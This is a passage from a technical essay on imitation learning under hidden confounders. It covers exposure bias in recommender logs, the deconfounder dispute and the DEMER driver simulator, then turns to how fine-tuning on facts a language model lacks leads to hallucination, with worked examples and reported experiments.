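Engineers use such logs to learn what to recommend, by estimating how a user would respond to an item if the system showed it to her. They also use them to build a *simulated user*, a policy that clicks as she would, and then train a recommender on it by trial and error. Only the second use is strictly imitation learning, with the user as the expert, but both require knowing how users respond to items that the old system might never have shown them. A wrong estimate can do more harm in a simulator, because trial and error leads the recommender towards items that the simulated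 user clicks more often than a real user would.

### What the log of a click leaves out

Logs contain responses only to items that users came across, which is rarely a random selection. This is called *exposure bias*. *The Deconfounded Recommender* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of people who pick films by directors they like and then tend to like those films. The director affects both whether a rating exists and how high it is. An earlier recommender creates the same problem if it chose items using something that also affects the user's taste, such as where she lives.

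An item's position on the screen also affects whether users click it. Suppose that everyone looks at the top item of a list, but only one person in five looks as far as the tenth. Then an item that half of users would click if they noticed it gets clicks from 50% of users when it is at the top and 10% when it is tenth. A model can allow for this if the log includes positions. If the log omits them, and the old system put items at the top for people it expected to like them, position is another confounder. An unrecorded discount is also a confounder, because it leads more people to look at a product and makes them more likely to buy it.

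A user's mood often lasts for a whole session, so her first few clicks are evidence of it. A simulated user trained on histories can therefore latch onto its own early choices. If it happens to skip two comedies, it becomes more likely to skip the third. This is harder to notice than in a driving model, since a user who skips comedies all evening looks normal.

Out of habit, someone may play one more video at two in the morning and regret it the next day. An accurate simulated user should reproduce the habit, because it is part of how she decides, but a recommender trained to maximise the simulated user's clicks will exploit it. Better records of what the system showed her would not help, because she would have clicked anyway. Engineers need other evidence of what she endorses, such as her answer when they ask her the next morning.

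### An approval rate of 0.74 that should be 0.50

The following example is invented. Half the users of a film service have a trait that the log doesn't record. They like a certain film with probability 0.8, and everyone else likes it with probability 0.2. The old system could detect the trait, and showed the film to 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. Everyone who saw the film rated it. The approval rate in the log is

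$$P(\text{like} \mid \text{shown}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.37}{0.50} = 0.74.$$

If the system showed the film to everyone, the rate would be

$$P(\text{like} \mid do(\text{show})) = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.50.$$

A simulated user cloned from this log approves of the film 74% of the time. Suppose a second film appeals to 60% of each group. A recommender trained on the simulated user will show everyone the first film, and only half of the real users will like it.

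A common correction for exposure bias divides each rating by its *propensity*, the probability that the user would see the item, so that ratings from unlikely viewers count for more. With the true propensities of 0.9 and 0.1, the correction gives the correct rate of 0.50. But an engineer who doesn't know the trait knows only that half of all users saw the film, and so uses a propensity of 0.5 for everyone. Every rating then counts double, and the corrected rate is $0.37/0.5 = 0.74$, as before.

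Li, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations*, prove that this failure is general. Let $o$ be 1 if the user saw the item and 0 otherwise, let $p$ be the propensity given the recorded features, and let $e$ be the quantity that the engineer wants to average. Even when $p$ is exactly right, the corrected average is off by

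$$\mathrm{Cov}\Big(\frac{o-p}{p},\ e\Big),$$

which is 0.24 in the example. The same problem affects a more elaborate correction that also fills in estimates for the missing ratings.

Randomised exposure, in which the system picks viewers at random, removes the bias because both groups are equally likely to see the film. The approval rate then averages 0.50. With 100 randomly chosen viewers, the standard error is 0.05, so the estimate will almost always be closer to the true rate than one from a log of a million ordinary viewers. Random selection doesn't reveal who has the trait, however, so the system still can't pick the right film for each person.

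### Correcting a large log with a few random ratings

Random exposure gives users a worse service, because most people dislike most random items. Two public datasets include ratings of randomly chosen items. In Yahoo! R3, 15,400 users gave about 312,000 ratings to songs they had chosen from a catalogue of 1,000, and 5,400 of these users also rated ten random songs each. In the Coat dataset, 290 people each rated 24 coats they had chosen and 16 random ones.

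Li and colleagues used a twentieth of the random ratings to correct a model trained on the self-chosen ones, and most of the rest to test it. For songs, the correction used 2,700 random ratings, fewer than three per song. Their method weights each self-chosen rating so that the model's weighted average error on those ratings equals its average error on the random ones. Among the sets of weights that achieve this, it selects the most even. In the film example, giving each approval a weight of 0.68 and each disapproval a weight of 1.92 would lower the average of the self-chosen ratings to 0.50.

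The table shows how well the top five places in each model's ranking matched users' ratings of random items, where 1 is a perfect match. AutoDebias, an earlier method, uses these ratings to tune its propensities and its estimates of missing ratings.

| Training method | Songs | Coats |
|---|---|---|
| Logged ratings only | 0.550 | 0.500 |
| Logged ratings, corrected by propensities | 0.549 | 0.509 |
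| Random ratings only | 0.449 | 0.358 |
| Logged and random ratings pooled | 0.554 | 0.503 |
| Logged ratings with balancing weights | 0.579 | 0.511 |
| AutoDebias | 0.645 | 0.522 |
| AutoDebias with balancing weights | 0.670 | 0.544 |

Random ratings alone did worst, because there were too few to learn individual tastes from. Pooling them with the log hardly helped, since logged ratings outnumbered them by more than a hundred to one for songs. They were much more useful for checking the log. The balancing weights improved every method Li and colleagues combined them with, but only modestly, and on songs the tuning in AutoDebias contributed more. The gains may have been modest partly because the weights only have to make two overall averages equal. Many weightings do that, and some would still leave the model wrong about particular groups of users.

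### Inferring the trait from everything the system showed

Wang, Liang and colleagues try to correct the log without random exposure. Their method applies the *deconfounder*, which Yixin Wang and David Blei proposed in 2018. If a hidden trait affected which films a user saw, it probably affected many films, so the full list of films she saw contains clues to it.

The film example shows how this can work. Suppose the old system treated other films in the same way, deciding separately for each one with the same 90% and 10% probabilities. Among users who saw both the first film and one of the others, 98.8% have the trait, and 79.3% like the first film. Among those who saw the first film but not the other, half have the trait and 50% like it. If $x$ is the approval rate of people with the trait and $y$ that of everyone else, then

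$$0.988\,x + 0.012\,y = 0.793, \qquad 0.5\,x + 0.5\,y = 0.5.$$

The solution is $x = 0.8$ and $y = 0.2$. Half of all users have the trait, so the rate for everyone is 0.50. Nobody had to record the trait, because the analyst can calculate the shares of 98.8% and 50% from how often films occur together, if there are at least three films.

Real tastes are not a single yes-or-no trait, so the deconfounded recommender fits a more flexible model of who saw what. It gives each user $u$ a vector $\pi_u$ and each film $i$ a vector $\lambda_i$, and models exposure $a_{ui}$ as a random count with mean $\pi_u^\top\lambda_i$. From the fitted model it calculates $\hat a_{ui}$, the exposure that it would expect for this user and film. This is the *substitute confounder*. The program then adds it to an ordinary rating model:

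$$y_{ui}(a) = \theta_u^\top\beta_i\, a + \gamma_u\,\hat a_{ui} + \text{noise}.$$

Here $\theta_u$ describes the user's taste, $\beta_i$ describes the film, and $\gamma_u$ measures how much the user's ratings depend on expected exposure. Wang and colleagues describe a fan of westerns who lives where foreign films are hard to find, but who has seen and enjoyed two Korean dramas. An ordinary model gives little weight to two ratings out of many, but theirs gives them more because she was so unlikely to come across the dramas.

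They prove that the method is unbiased as the number of films grows, if the exposure model is right and no hidden confounder affects the exposure to only one film. A poster campaign for a single film would violate the second condition, because it can't be detected from data on who saw the other films.

### The dispute over the deconfounder

*On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (D'Amour, 2019) gave two counterexamples to the general claim that many exposures can stand in for an unobserved confounder. In the first, all relationships are linear and all noise is Gaussian, so the exposures don't determine the scale of the confounder. An analyst who assumes a different scale can adjust the estimated effects of the exposures to compensate and fit the data equally well. In D'Amour's numerical example, the effects that fitted the data ranged from the wrong sign to nearly twice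 the true size, and adding more exposures did not narrow the range.

In the second counterexample, the analyst knows exactly how the hidden trait and the exposures are related, but still can't determine the approval rate for the whole population. In the film example, 90% of the users who saw the film have the trait and 74% approve, but the log doesn't show how approval differs between users with and without the trait. If everyone without the trait approves, then 71% of those with it do, and the rate for the whole population is 0.86. If nobody without the trait approves, then 82% of those with it do, and the rate for the whole population is 0.41. Without further assumptions, any rate between these two is consistent with the data.

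The earlier solution avoided this by comparing users who had seen a second film with users who had not. That comparison assumes that seeing the second film doesn't change anyone's opinion of the first. If it could, as with a sequel, the two groups no longer share the unknowns $x$ and $y$, and the equations have no unique solution. D'Amour allows the outcome to depend on all the exposures in any way, and proves that the effect is then unidentifiable unless there is no confounding.

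More films make the trait easier to infer. But when a list of films reveals the trait almost perfectly, hardly anyone from the other group has seen the same list, so the data can't show how that group would respond to it. Imai and Jiang make a similar objection in *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2019), and warn that the restrictions needed to overcome it may severely limit where the method applies.

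Wang and colleagues reply in a footnote that their recommender estimates only the effect of seeing a film on that film's rating, and that D'Amour's examples rest on a different assumption. This is reasonable for films that people judge separately. Wang and Blei, in *Multiple Causes* (2019), develop the same idea by using some exposures as *proxies*, or indirect measurements of the hidden factor, when estimating the effects of others. D'Amour also recommends proxies. In a simulation with 15,000 records, he found that a trivial choice in the fitting procedure could move the estimate anywhere within the possible range. After he added two proxies, that choice hardly mattered, although the estimates still varied considerably.

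The deconfounder looks for a variable that makes the exposures independent of one another, on the premise that this variable will also remove the confounding. Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019) reject that premise in *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"*. In an invented example, the old system chose who saw a second film by tossing a fair coin for each user, but reversed the result for people with the trait. The trait influenced both exposures, yet half the people with the trait and half of those without it saw the second film, so the two exposures are independent. An exposure model therefore has no dependence to explain, and the approval rate for the first film stays at 0.74.

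The exchange ended in partial agreement. After Ogburn and colleagues published formal counterexamples in 2020, Wang and Blei replied in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* (2020) that the counterexamples did not satisfy the method's assumptions. In an update to *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2020), Ogburn and colleagues describe two of those assumptions as new, but agree that they are sufficient. The remaining question is whether real logs satisfy them. In an earlier reply, also called *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2019), Wang and Blei had advised against using the method when one exposure causes another, as in a time series. Most recommender logs are time series of this kind, because someone who clicks on a western will probably see more westerns.

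Wang and colleagues tested the deconfounded recommender on ratings of randomly chosen items in Yahoo! R3 and Coat, using three kinds of rating model. The table gives the mean squared error (lower is better) on the randomly chosen songs in Yahoo! R3, for users who were also in the training data.

| Rating model | Uncorrected | Corrected by propensities | Deconfounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic matrix factorisation | 1.963 | 1.893 | 1.768 |
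| Poisson matrix factorisation | 1.539 | 1.513 | 1.447 |
| Weighted matrix factorisation | 2.047 | 1.845 | 1.658 |

Deconfounding helped all three models, but the choice of model mattered more, since the Poisson model without deconfounding beat the other two with it. The propensities in the middle column came from a fixed formula based on the rating, so better estimates might have narrowed the gap. The gains were smaller for coats, where one model did not improve at all and another's error rose from 1.490 to 1.540 for people absent from the training data.

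These results show that expected exposure is a useful input, but not that it captures the hidden confounders. Expected exposure also contains information about what a user tends to watch, which could improve predictions even if the confounding remained.

### DEMER: a hidden policy in a simulator of drivers

Didi Chuxing, a Chinese ride-hailing company, recommends daily programmes to its drivers to help them complete more orders, and adjusts each programme according to how the driver responds. In *Environment Reconstruction with Hidden Confounders for Reinforcement Learning based Recommendation*, Shang, Qin and colleagues (2019) built simulated drivers from the company's records to train a better recommender without experimenting on real drivers. The drivers are the recommender's users, and what they do on the road is part of their response. Special events and many other factors affect that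 response but are missing from the records.

An earlier method, MAIL, learns two policies together, one for the platform and one for the driver, and assumes that nothing else influences them. The new method, DEMER, adds a third policy to represent the hidden factor. At each step:

- The platform's policy $\pi_p$ sees the driver's fixed characteristics and last response, and recommends a programme.
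- The hidden policy $\pi_h$ sees all of this and the programme, and produces an influence in the same format as a programme.
- The driver's policy $\pi_d$ sees everything so far, including the hidden influence, and produces the driver's response.

Nobody has data on the hidden influence, so the researchers train the last two policies as one joint policy, from recorded inputs to recorded responses. Training is adversarial, as in GAIL. The policies generate a run from a real driver's starting situation, and a separate network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish generated steps from recorded ones. It judges the platform's choice of programme both alone and together with the driver's response. The platform's policy and the joint policy each earn more reward when the discriminator rates their steps as more likely to be real. The hidden policy gets no reward of its own and is trained only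 through its effect on the driver's response.

Shang and colleagues first tried this in an artificial world with a seven-day cycle. The platform pushed a driver's activity up when it was below one threshold, and a hidden rule pushed it down when it was above another. DEMER's policies looked more like the true rules than MAIL's did, and its hidden policy roughly reproduced the hidden rule's threshold. The researchers then compared four simulators on records from Didi. The first column of results measures how probable each simulator made the drivers' actual responses in later data. The other two columns give the correlation between simulated and real trends.

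| Simulator | Log-likelihood | Trend in completed orders | Trend in driver income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 18.00 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| GAIL | 17.85 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| MAIL | 14.52 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| DEMER | 21.21 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

Cloning predicted single responses better than MAIL but missed the trends entirely. DEMER did best on two of the three measures and was slightly behind MAIL on the third.

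Next, the researchers trained a recommender in each of the four simulators and compared the recommenders in two further simulators, which they built from later data using MAIL and DEMER. The recommender trained with DEMER led to the most completed orders in both. Finally, they tested this recommender live in three cities, randomly splitting the drivers in each city into two equal groups. One group used the DEMER-trained recommender and the other used the company's existing one. The first group completed 11.7% more orders and earned 8.7% more. In the city with the largest effect, both differences were about 18%.

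The drivers were split at random, so the live test is good evidence that the new recommender was better than the old one. The test doesn't isolate the effect of modelling a hidden factor, because no group received recommendations from a recommender trained with MAIL. Only the comparison in simulators tests that effect, and those simulators were built with the same two methods.

There is also a reason to doubt that DEMER recovers hidden confounders at all. The combined policy can be written as

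$$\pi_{\text{joint}}(o, a) = \pi_d\big(o, a, \pi_h(o, a)\big),$$

where $o$ is the recorded observation and $a$ the recommended programme. Nothing on the right-hand side comes from outside the record. A single larger network could compute the same function. If $\pi_h$ acts at random, it adds a new disturbance at every step, but it still can't represent a trait that one driver has and another lacks when their records are identical. In the film example, the hidden policy would see only that a user had been shown the film, and the simulated user would still approve 74% of the time. The artificial world doesn't test this case, because its hidden rule depended entirely on recorded variables. The third policy may still have helped by giving the network a useful structure.

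### When the mix of hidden contexts changes

The film example can also be described as a change in the mix of users. People with the trait make up 90% of those who saw the film but only half of the population. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* analyses such changes when the expert makes the recommendations. The recordings omit the context, perhaps for privacy or because engineers added that feature later, but the learner can see it once deployed. The learner can also act in the environment during training.

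This example is invented, but its structure comes from the paper. Suppose the assistant in a video shop gives families a comedy and couples a drama, which is what each wants, and the shop's records list the films but not the customers. If 70% of the customers were families, 70% of the recorded films are comedies. A learner that will also serve 70% families, and treats all families alike and all couples alike, can match that proportion only by giving comedies to families. But if families and couples are equally common, half the films are comedies whether the learner gets every customer right or every customer wrong, so it can't tell the two policies apart.

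A change in the mix of customers is worse. If the learner works in a shop where only 30% of customers are families, it can still produce 70% comedies, but only by giving them to the couples. This disappoints every customer, even though the learner's output matches the recordings perfectly.

The researchers prove several results about when this can happen. They assume that every context in use also occurred in the recordings.

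| What the learner has | What the paper proves |
|---|---|
| No reward, same mix | The learner can narrow the choice to policies that match the recorded states and actions, but no further |
| No reward, mix changed in an unknown way, context affects the reward but not what happens next | Two policies can fit the recordings equally well when either could be the best or the worst possible |
| No reward, mix changed in an unknown way, context does not affect the reward | Every policy that matches the recordings is optimal |
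| Reward, mix changed in an unknown way | The learner can converge on an optimal policy and still use the recordings |

In the first case, the learner can limit the damage by picking one of the matching policies at random for each episode. On average, this does at least as well as the worst of them. The video shop belongs to the second case, because a customer leaves with whatever film the learner chose, and only the customer's satisfaction depends on who they are.

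For the third case, the researchers used a grid of four rooms where an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a mine. The recordings left out the positions of the walls, which the learner could see when it acted. Changing how often each wall layout occurred made little difference, because reaching the goal was worth the same in every layout. The theorem seems to need one more condition, because if the walls had blocked the goal in most of the recordings, a learner could match the expert's low success rate while failing in layouts where the goal was easy to reach. Recommendation is rarely like the four-room task, because it exists to serve people who value the same item differently.

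A limit on how far the mix of customers can change may be enough to rule out the wrong policy. Suppose the new shop has 60% families and the recordings contain 70% comedies. If the assistant served everyone correctly, 70% of the recorded customers were families, and the odds of a family have changed by a factor of about 1.6. If he served everyone incorrectly, only 30% were families, and the odds have changed by a factor of 3.5. An engineer who knows that the odds can't have changed by more than a factor of two can dismiss the second explanation.

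When the learner receives rewards, the researchers combine them with a bonus for resembling the expert. To allow for a changed mix, the program draws several random weightings of the recordings and uses the one closest to the learner's current behaviour. Each weighting applies to whole trajectories, because the context stays the same throughout each one. In the shop with 30% families, a weighting that reduces comedies to 30% lets the correct policy match the recordings. The reversed policy can also match them under a different weighting, but its customers are unhappy, so it earns a low reward. The proof shows that this procedure converges, but not that it learns faster than it would without the recordings.

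The researchers tested the theory in RecSim, a simulator of recommender users, with slates of ten documents and 20 hidden features per user. An optimal recommender that saw all the features produced 100 demonstrations. The researchers then gradually changed the population until it was the mirror image of the original. For example, the first feature's average rose from about 0.27 in the demonstrations to 0.71 after the full change, while the last feature's average fell.

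When the population did not change, imitation without rewards reached the optimal score. The score fell as the population changed, and after the full change the policy's performance was catastrophic, even though it still appeared to match the expert by its own training measure. When the learner also received rewards, the recordings improved its performance even after a strong change in the population. The researchers chose these populations to test extreme cases and say the populations are not necessarily realistic.

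### Testing a simulated user

A simulated user that approves of the film 74% of the time would pass a test on more logs from the old system, because 74% of the users in those logs approve of it, but would fail a test on users who were shown the film at random. A simulator's accuracy on ordinary logs is therefore weak evidence of how useful it will be for training a new recommender, which will match items to people differently.

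This also applies when a language model simulates the user. An engineer can give the model a description of a person and her history, and ask what she would click. The model may have learned a great deal about films and the people who like them, but if the description omits the trait, it can only guess. Its guess will fit the old system's audience or the whole population, depending on what information the engineer provides about how the person came to see the film.

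An engineer could instead write the trait into the descriptions, so that half of the simulated users have it. The engineer then controls context that was hidden before, but has to know which traits matter and how common they are. If 90% of the descriptions include the trait, the simulated approval rate is again 0.74. A wrong mix can mislead a recommender even when every simulated user behaves exactly like the person described.

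The most direct test is to train one recommender on each of two simulators that differ only in how they handle unseen causes, then assign real users to the recommenders at random. Shang and colleagues came close to this in their live test, which lacked only a group of users for a recommender trained on the simpler simulator.

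## What authors know and their text leaves out

Although a recommender's log often records what was on the user's screen when she clicked, a web page seldom records what its author had at hand while writing. Yet Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, call imitation learning the dominant way of understanding how language models are trained. Levine, in *Offline RL and Large Language Models*, states the idea literally, saying that a language model models the buttons people press on their keyboards.

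It does so for a great many people at once. Let $x_{<t}$ be the text so far, $x_t$ the next token, and $h$ everything that influenced the author and isn't on the page, including who the author is. A perfect predictor outputs

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_h P(h \mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, h).$$

This is the same average that a clone learned in the five-armed bandit, where $h$ was the correct arm. The first factor is what the earlier text shows about the author's situation, and the second is what an author in that situation would write next.

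### What the earlier text reveals

A text usually reveals its audience within a few lines, because writers choose different words for children than for surgeons. It reveals its purpose less reliably. Suppose advertisers write one in five product reviews, and 30% of their reviews use the word "revolutionary" in the first sentence, compared with 2% of those by ordinary customers. Once the word has appeared, the chance that an advertiser is writing is $0.06/(0.06 + 0.016)$, or 79%, and the model can predict more praise. But an advertiser who has learned to write like a customer leaves no such clue.

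Facts that the author looked up are often impossible to infer from the preceding text. A person's name and career don't determine her birthday, for example, so a biography gives no hint of the date before stating it. But the date may have appeared in another document the model was trained on, so whether a fact is hidden depends on the model's training data.

Authors also leave out reasoning. If a text reads "17 times 24 is", those words completely determine the next number, and the author has left out only the working. But a model that can't multiply in one step is as uncertain about the number as if it depended on information missing from the text. Leo Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) illustrates this with a calculator. A model that is worse at mental arithmetic than the person it copies will use the calculator too rarely, even though it has all the information that person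 had.

Deleted drafts probably leave the fewest traces. Suppose there are five equally promising ways to prove a theorem and only one works. A mathematician tries them in turn and publishes the one that works. Every published proof begins with the right approach, and its opening lines don't show that the author had ruled out others. A model that can't predict which approach will work copies the confident opening and picks the wrong approach four times out of five.

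### Copying someone who knows more, or less

Gao argues that someone who knows more than the model about everyday matters asks fewer questions than the model should. A clone of that person asks just as few, so it has to fill in what the person knew. By the formula above, sampling the next words is equivalent to drawing a value of $h$ from the model's own beliefs and then writing as if it had observed that value. Gao stresses that if engineers forget to supply a piece of information, nothing in the output shows that the model guessed it. He also describes the reverse error, in which a clone of someone who knows less than the model gathers information it doesn't need and then ignores it to reach the decision that person would have reached.

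John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a 2023 talk about *fine-tuning*, a later and much smaller stage of training that often uses questions with example answers. The Decoder reported that he compared the facts a model has picked up to a graph, and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads from it. If the graph already includes the genre of *Star Wars*, an example answer of "sci-fi" teaches the model to give answers that are in its graph. But an example answer of "Solo" to a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film teaches the model to answer without the relevant fact if that name isn't in the graph.

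Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restates the argument at length and applies it to models trained on another model's answers. The student model learns to make up facts when the teacher model's answers contain facts the student lacks, and it may learn to say "I don't know" to questions it could answer but the teacher could not.

### A hundred birthdays

In an invented example, a writer prepares 100 questions, each asking for someone's birthday. He looks up every date and writes it as the answer. The model can already recall 60 of the dates.

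Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the writer's words. For the 60 familiar people, the model lowers this loss by reporting what it recalls. For each of the other 40, suppose it gives probability $\alpha$ to "I don't know" and spreads the rest evenly over 365 days. The loss is then

$$-\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{365} = 5.90 - \ln(1-\alpha),$$

which is lowest when $\alpha = 0$. Answering "I don't know" half the time would add 0.69 to the loss, and doing so 99% of the time would add 4.6. Training therefore pushes the model towards always giving a date, although it has no idea which.

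A probability of 1/365 for each day accurately expresses ignorance of the date. But a user sees only one sampled date, which looks just like the dates the model recalls. If 100 new questions have the same mix of familiar and unfamiliar people, the model will get 60 right and almost all of the other 40 wrong, since guessing will get only about 0.1 of those 40 right on average.

Trained networks can be worse than this ideal. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) examined predictions about people absent from the training data and found that overconfident wrong answers began when the models started to acquire facts about other people, before any fine-tuning.

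The model can also memorise the 40 dates if they appear often enough in training. The loss on those questions then falls towards zero, but this doesn't help the model predict anyone else's birthday.

Now suppose the writer knows which dates the model can recall, and writes "I don't know" for the other 40. The same loss rewards admitting ignorance on those questions. The model can do well on all 100 if it has an internal signal of whether it can recall a date, and Schulman thought that language models do have one for simple questions. Dropping the 40 questions would not have the same effect, because every remaining demonstration would give a date and none would show what to do without one.

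A writer who works from memory causes the opposite problem. Suppose he knows 30 of the dates, all among the 60 the model has learned, and answers "I don't know" to the other 70 questions. The model can distinguish the 60 dates it has learned from the rest, but can't distinguish which 30 of them he knew. Its loss on those 60 questions is therefore lowest when it answers "I don't know" half the time.

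### Changing the answers to unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this reasoning on the language model Llama 2 7B in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. Before fine-tuning, they sampled 12 answers from the model to each question in TriviaQA, a quiz dataset, and counted the wrong ones to measure how unfamiliar the question was. They then fine-tuned three copies of the model on the same questions, with different labels for each copy.

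The first copy trained only on correct answers, and it gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. The second trained on "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions, and it said this more often as test questions became less familiar. The third trained on just as many "I don't know" labels, but the researchers placed them at random. It said "I don't know" equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions, so it withheld answers that it could have given. This resembles the case of the writer whose gaps in knowledge don't match the model's.

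Kang and colleagues explain the pattern as a "blind guess". When a model can't connect a question with its answer, it can still lower the loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. In a second test with multiple-choice questions, they made B the correct answer to half of the unfamiliar training questions and C the correct answer to the other half. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C, whatever the true answer was.

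These results support Schulman and Gao's central claim about what a model does when it lacks an answer. The copies differed only in their labels, which the researchers controlled. But a paragraph usually mixes familiar and unfamiliar facts, unlike a short quiz answer, which is either familiar or not.

### Damage to facts the model already had

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on unknown facts makes a model worse at using the facts it already has. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and questions from Wikidata about people, places and works. They collected 170 answers to each question, prompting the model with ten different sets of examples. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the answers was correct, as happened for 36% of the questions. They then varied the share of unknown facts in fine-tuning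 datasets of a fixed size.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate development questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did hardly any harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on test questions had fallen. A straight line fitted the results well:

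$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned to answer, each as a share of the whole dataset. With half the data unknown, learning all the unknown facts should cost about 4.2 percentage points. In the experiment, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

The damage was much greater when every training fact was unknown. After 50 passes, that model correctly answered only 55.8% of the test questions that the original model had consistently got right. A model trained on facts that the original consistently got right scored 98.4% on the same questions. The damage also affected kinds of question absent from the fine-tuning data.

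Gekhman and colleagues then relabelled the unknown facts as "I don't know". The table shows the results for all the test questions after 50 passes, calculated from their figures for the dataset in which half the facts were unknown.

| Answer given for unknown facts in training | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | "I don't know" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0.0 |
| "I don't know" | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

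Relabelling removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers, but also about a ninth of the correct ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Gekhman and colleagues also note that Llama 3's developers began matching fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in its first stage of training.

The experiment used only one model, but later work found the same pattern in others. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people with a birth year, death year, university and degree subject. They controlled what the model knew by teaching it some of these people beforehand and holding others back. When all the training questions about one attribute were unknown to the model, its accuracy on that attribute for known people fell by more than half. A small set of unknown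 birth years did more harm alone than when mixed with known ones, so the 60 familiar dates in the birthday example would offer some protection. Adding a few known facts near the end of training also repaired much of the damage.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the original design on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, but it did not fall when the model trained without them.

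### Learned guessing or interference

Gekhman and colleagues took the damage as a sign that the model had learned to give answers that its existing knowledge didn't support. Kaplan and colleagues tested this explanation by changing only the names in the new facts, using either realistic names for invented places, such as "Bergadena", or random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb42". If the explanation were right, the names shouldn't matter. But with realistic names, the model forgot more real facts as the number of new facts grew. After learning that Bergadena was in Greece, for example, it could start to misplace Milan. With random identifiers, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts.

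They conclude that a main cause is interference, in which new facts overwrite stored ones that have similar representations in the network. This is strong evidence about forgetting, but the test would not detect whether a model also learns to make up answers only for strings that look like identifiers.

The result of Kaplan and colleagues is weaker evidence against Schulman's argument. They count an answer as a hallucination only if the model answered that question correctly before fine-tuning, so they measure forgetting, as in the Milan example. Schulman was concerned with questions whose answers the model never had, such as a stranger's birthday, which a model can invent without having forgotten anything. The result of Kang and colleagues concerns this second problem, and the experiments of Kaplan and colleagues do not contradict that result.

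The same work helps answer an objection from readers who commented on Goldberg's post. One argued that the danger exists only if fine-tuning leaves the stored facts alone, because adjusting the whole network would teach it the new facts as well. Kaplan and colleagues adjusted the whole network, and it learned 95% of the new facts but lost many old ones. When they adjusted only the attention layers, which pass information between positions in the text, the model learned 1% of the new facts and kept its accuracy on old ones at 93%. In a third method, they added a penalty that kept the model's outputs close to those of an earlier copy. The model then learned almost as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning and lost only about 2 points of accuracy on old ones. None of these methods would train a model to respond "I don't know" when it hasn't stored a birthday, because all the demonstrations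 still contained an answer.

### Rewriting demonstrations claim by claim

Real fine-tuning answers are often several paragraphs long and can contain claims both familiar and unfamiliar to the model. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compared ways of adapting 3,468 volunteer-written answers to what Qwen 3 4B knew. In their own method, Recall Rewrite, they split each answer into separate claims and asked the untuned model five questions about each claim. They kept a claim if the model's answers supported it on at least two questions and contradicted it on no more than two. A second model then rewrote the answer without the other claims, or replaced it with a refusal if too little was left. About 79% of the factual claims remained.

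The table shows how each fine-tuned model did when asked for biographies of 500 people. Other language models checked the claims against Wikipedia.

| Answers used for fine-tuning | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0 |
| The untuned model's own answers | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0 |
| The untuned model's answers, with unsupported claims removed | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3 |
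| Volunteers' answers, with low-confidence claims removed | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1 |
| Volunteers' answers, with unrecalled claims removed (Recall Rewrite) | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2 |

Going by the figures, Recall Rewrite reduced unsupported claims from about 9,000 to 2,000, but it also halved the supported ones and made the model refuse half the requests. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the method made the model more cautious but did not improve its facts at the same length. Removing low-confidence claims is the more informative comparison for the argument about authors. It cut unsupported claims by about a third, while the model refused no more often and made almost as many supported claims. Training on the model's own answers did not help, because those answers contained its errors.

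### Errors without a better-informed author

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give a rival explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). It has two parts, neither of which refers to an author. The first is statistical and extends earlier work by Kalai and Vempala. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) summarises that work as deriving a minimum rate of hallucination for calibrated models on certain classes of facts. Birthdays are such a class, because no pattern predicts them. By this argument, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has finished only its first stage of training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Facts that occur only once matter because their frequency is a standard estimate of how much remains unseen.

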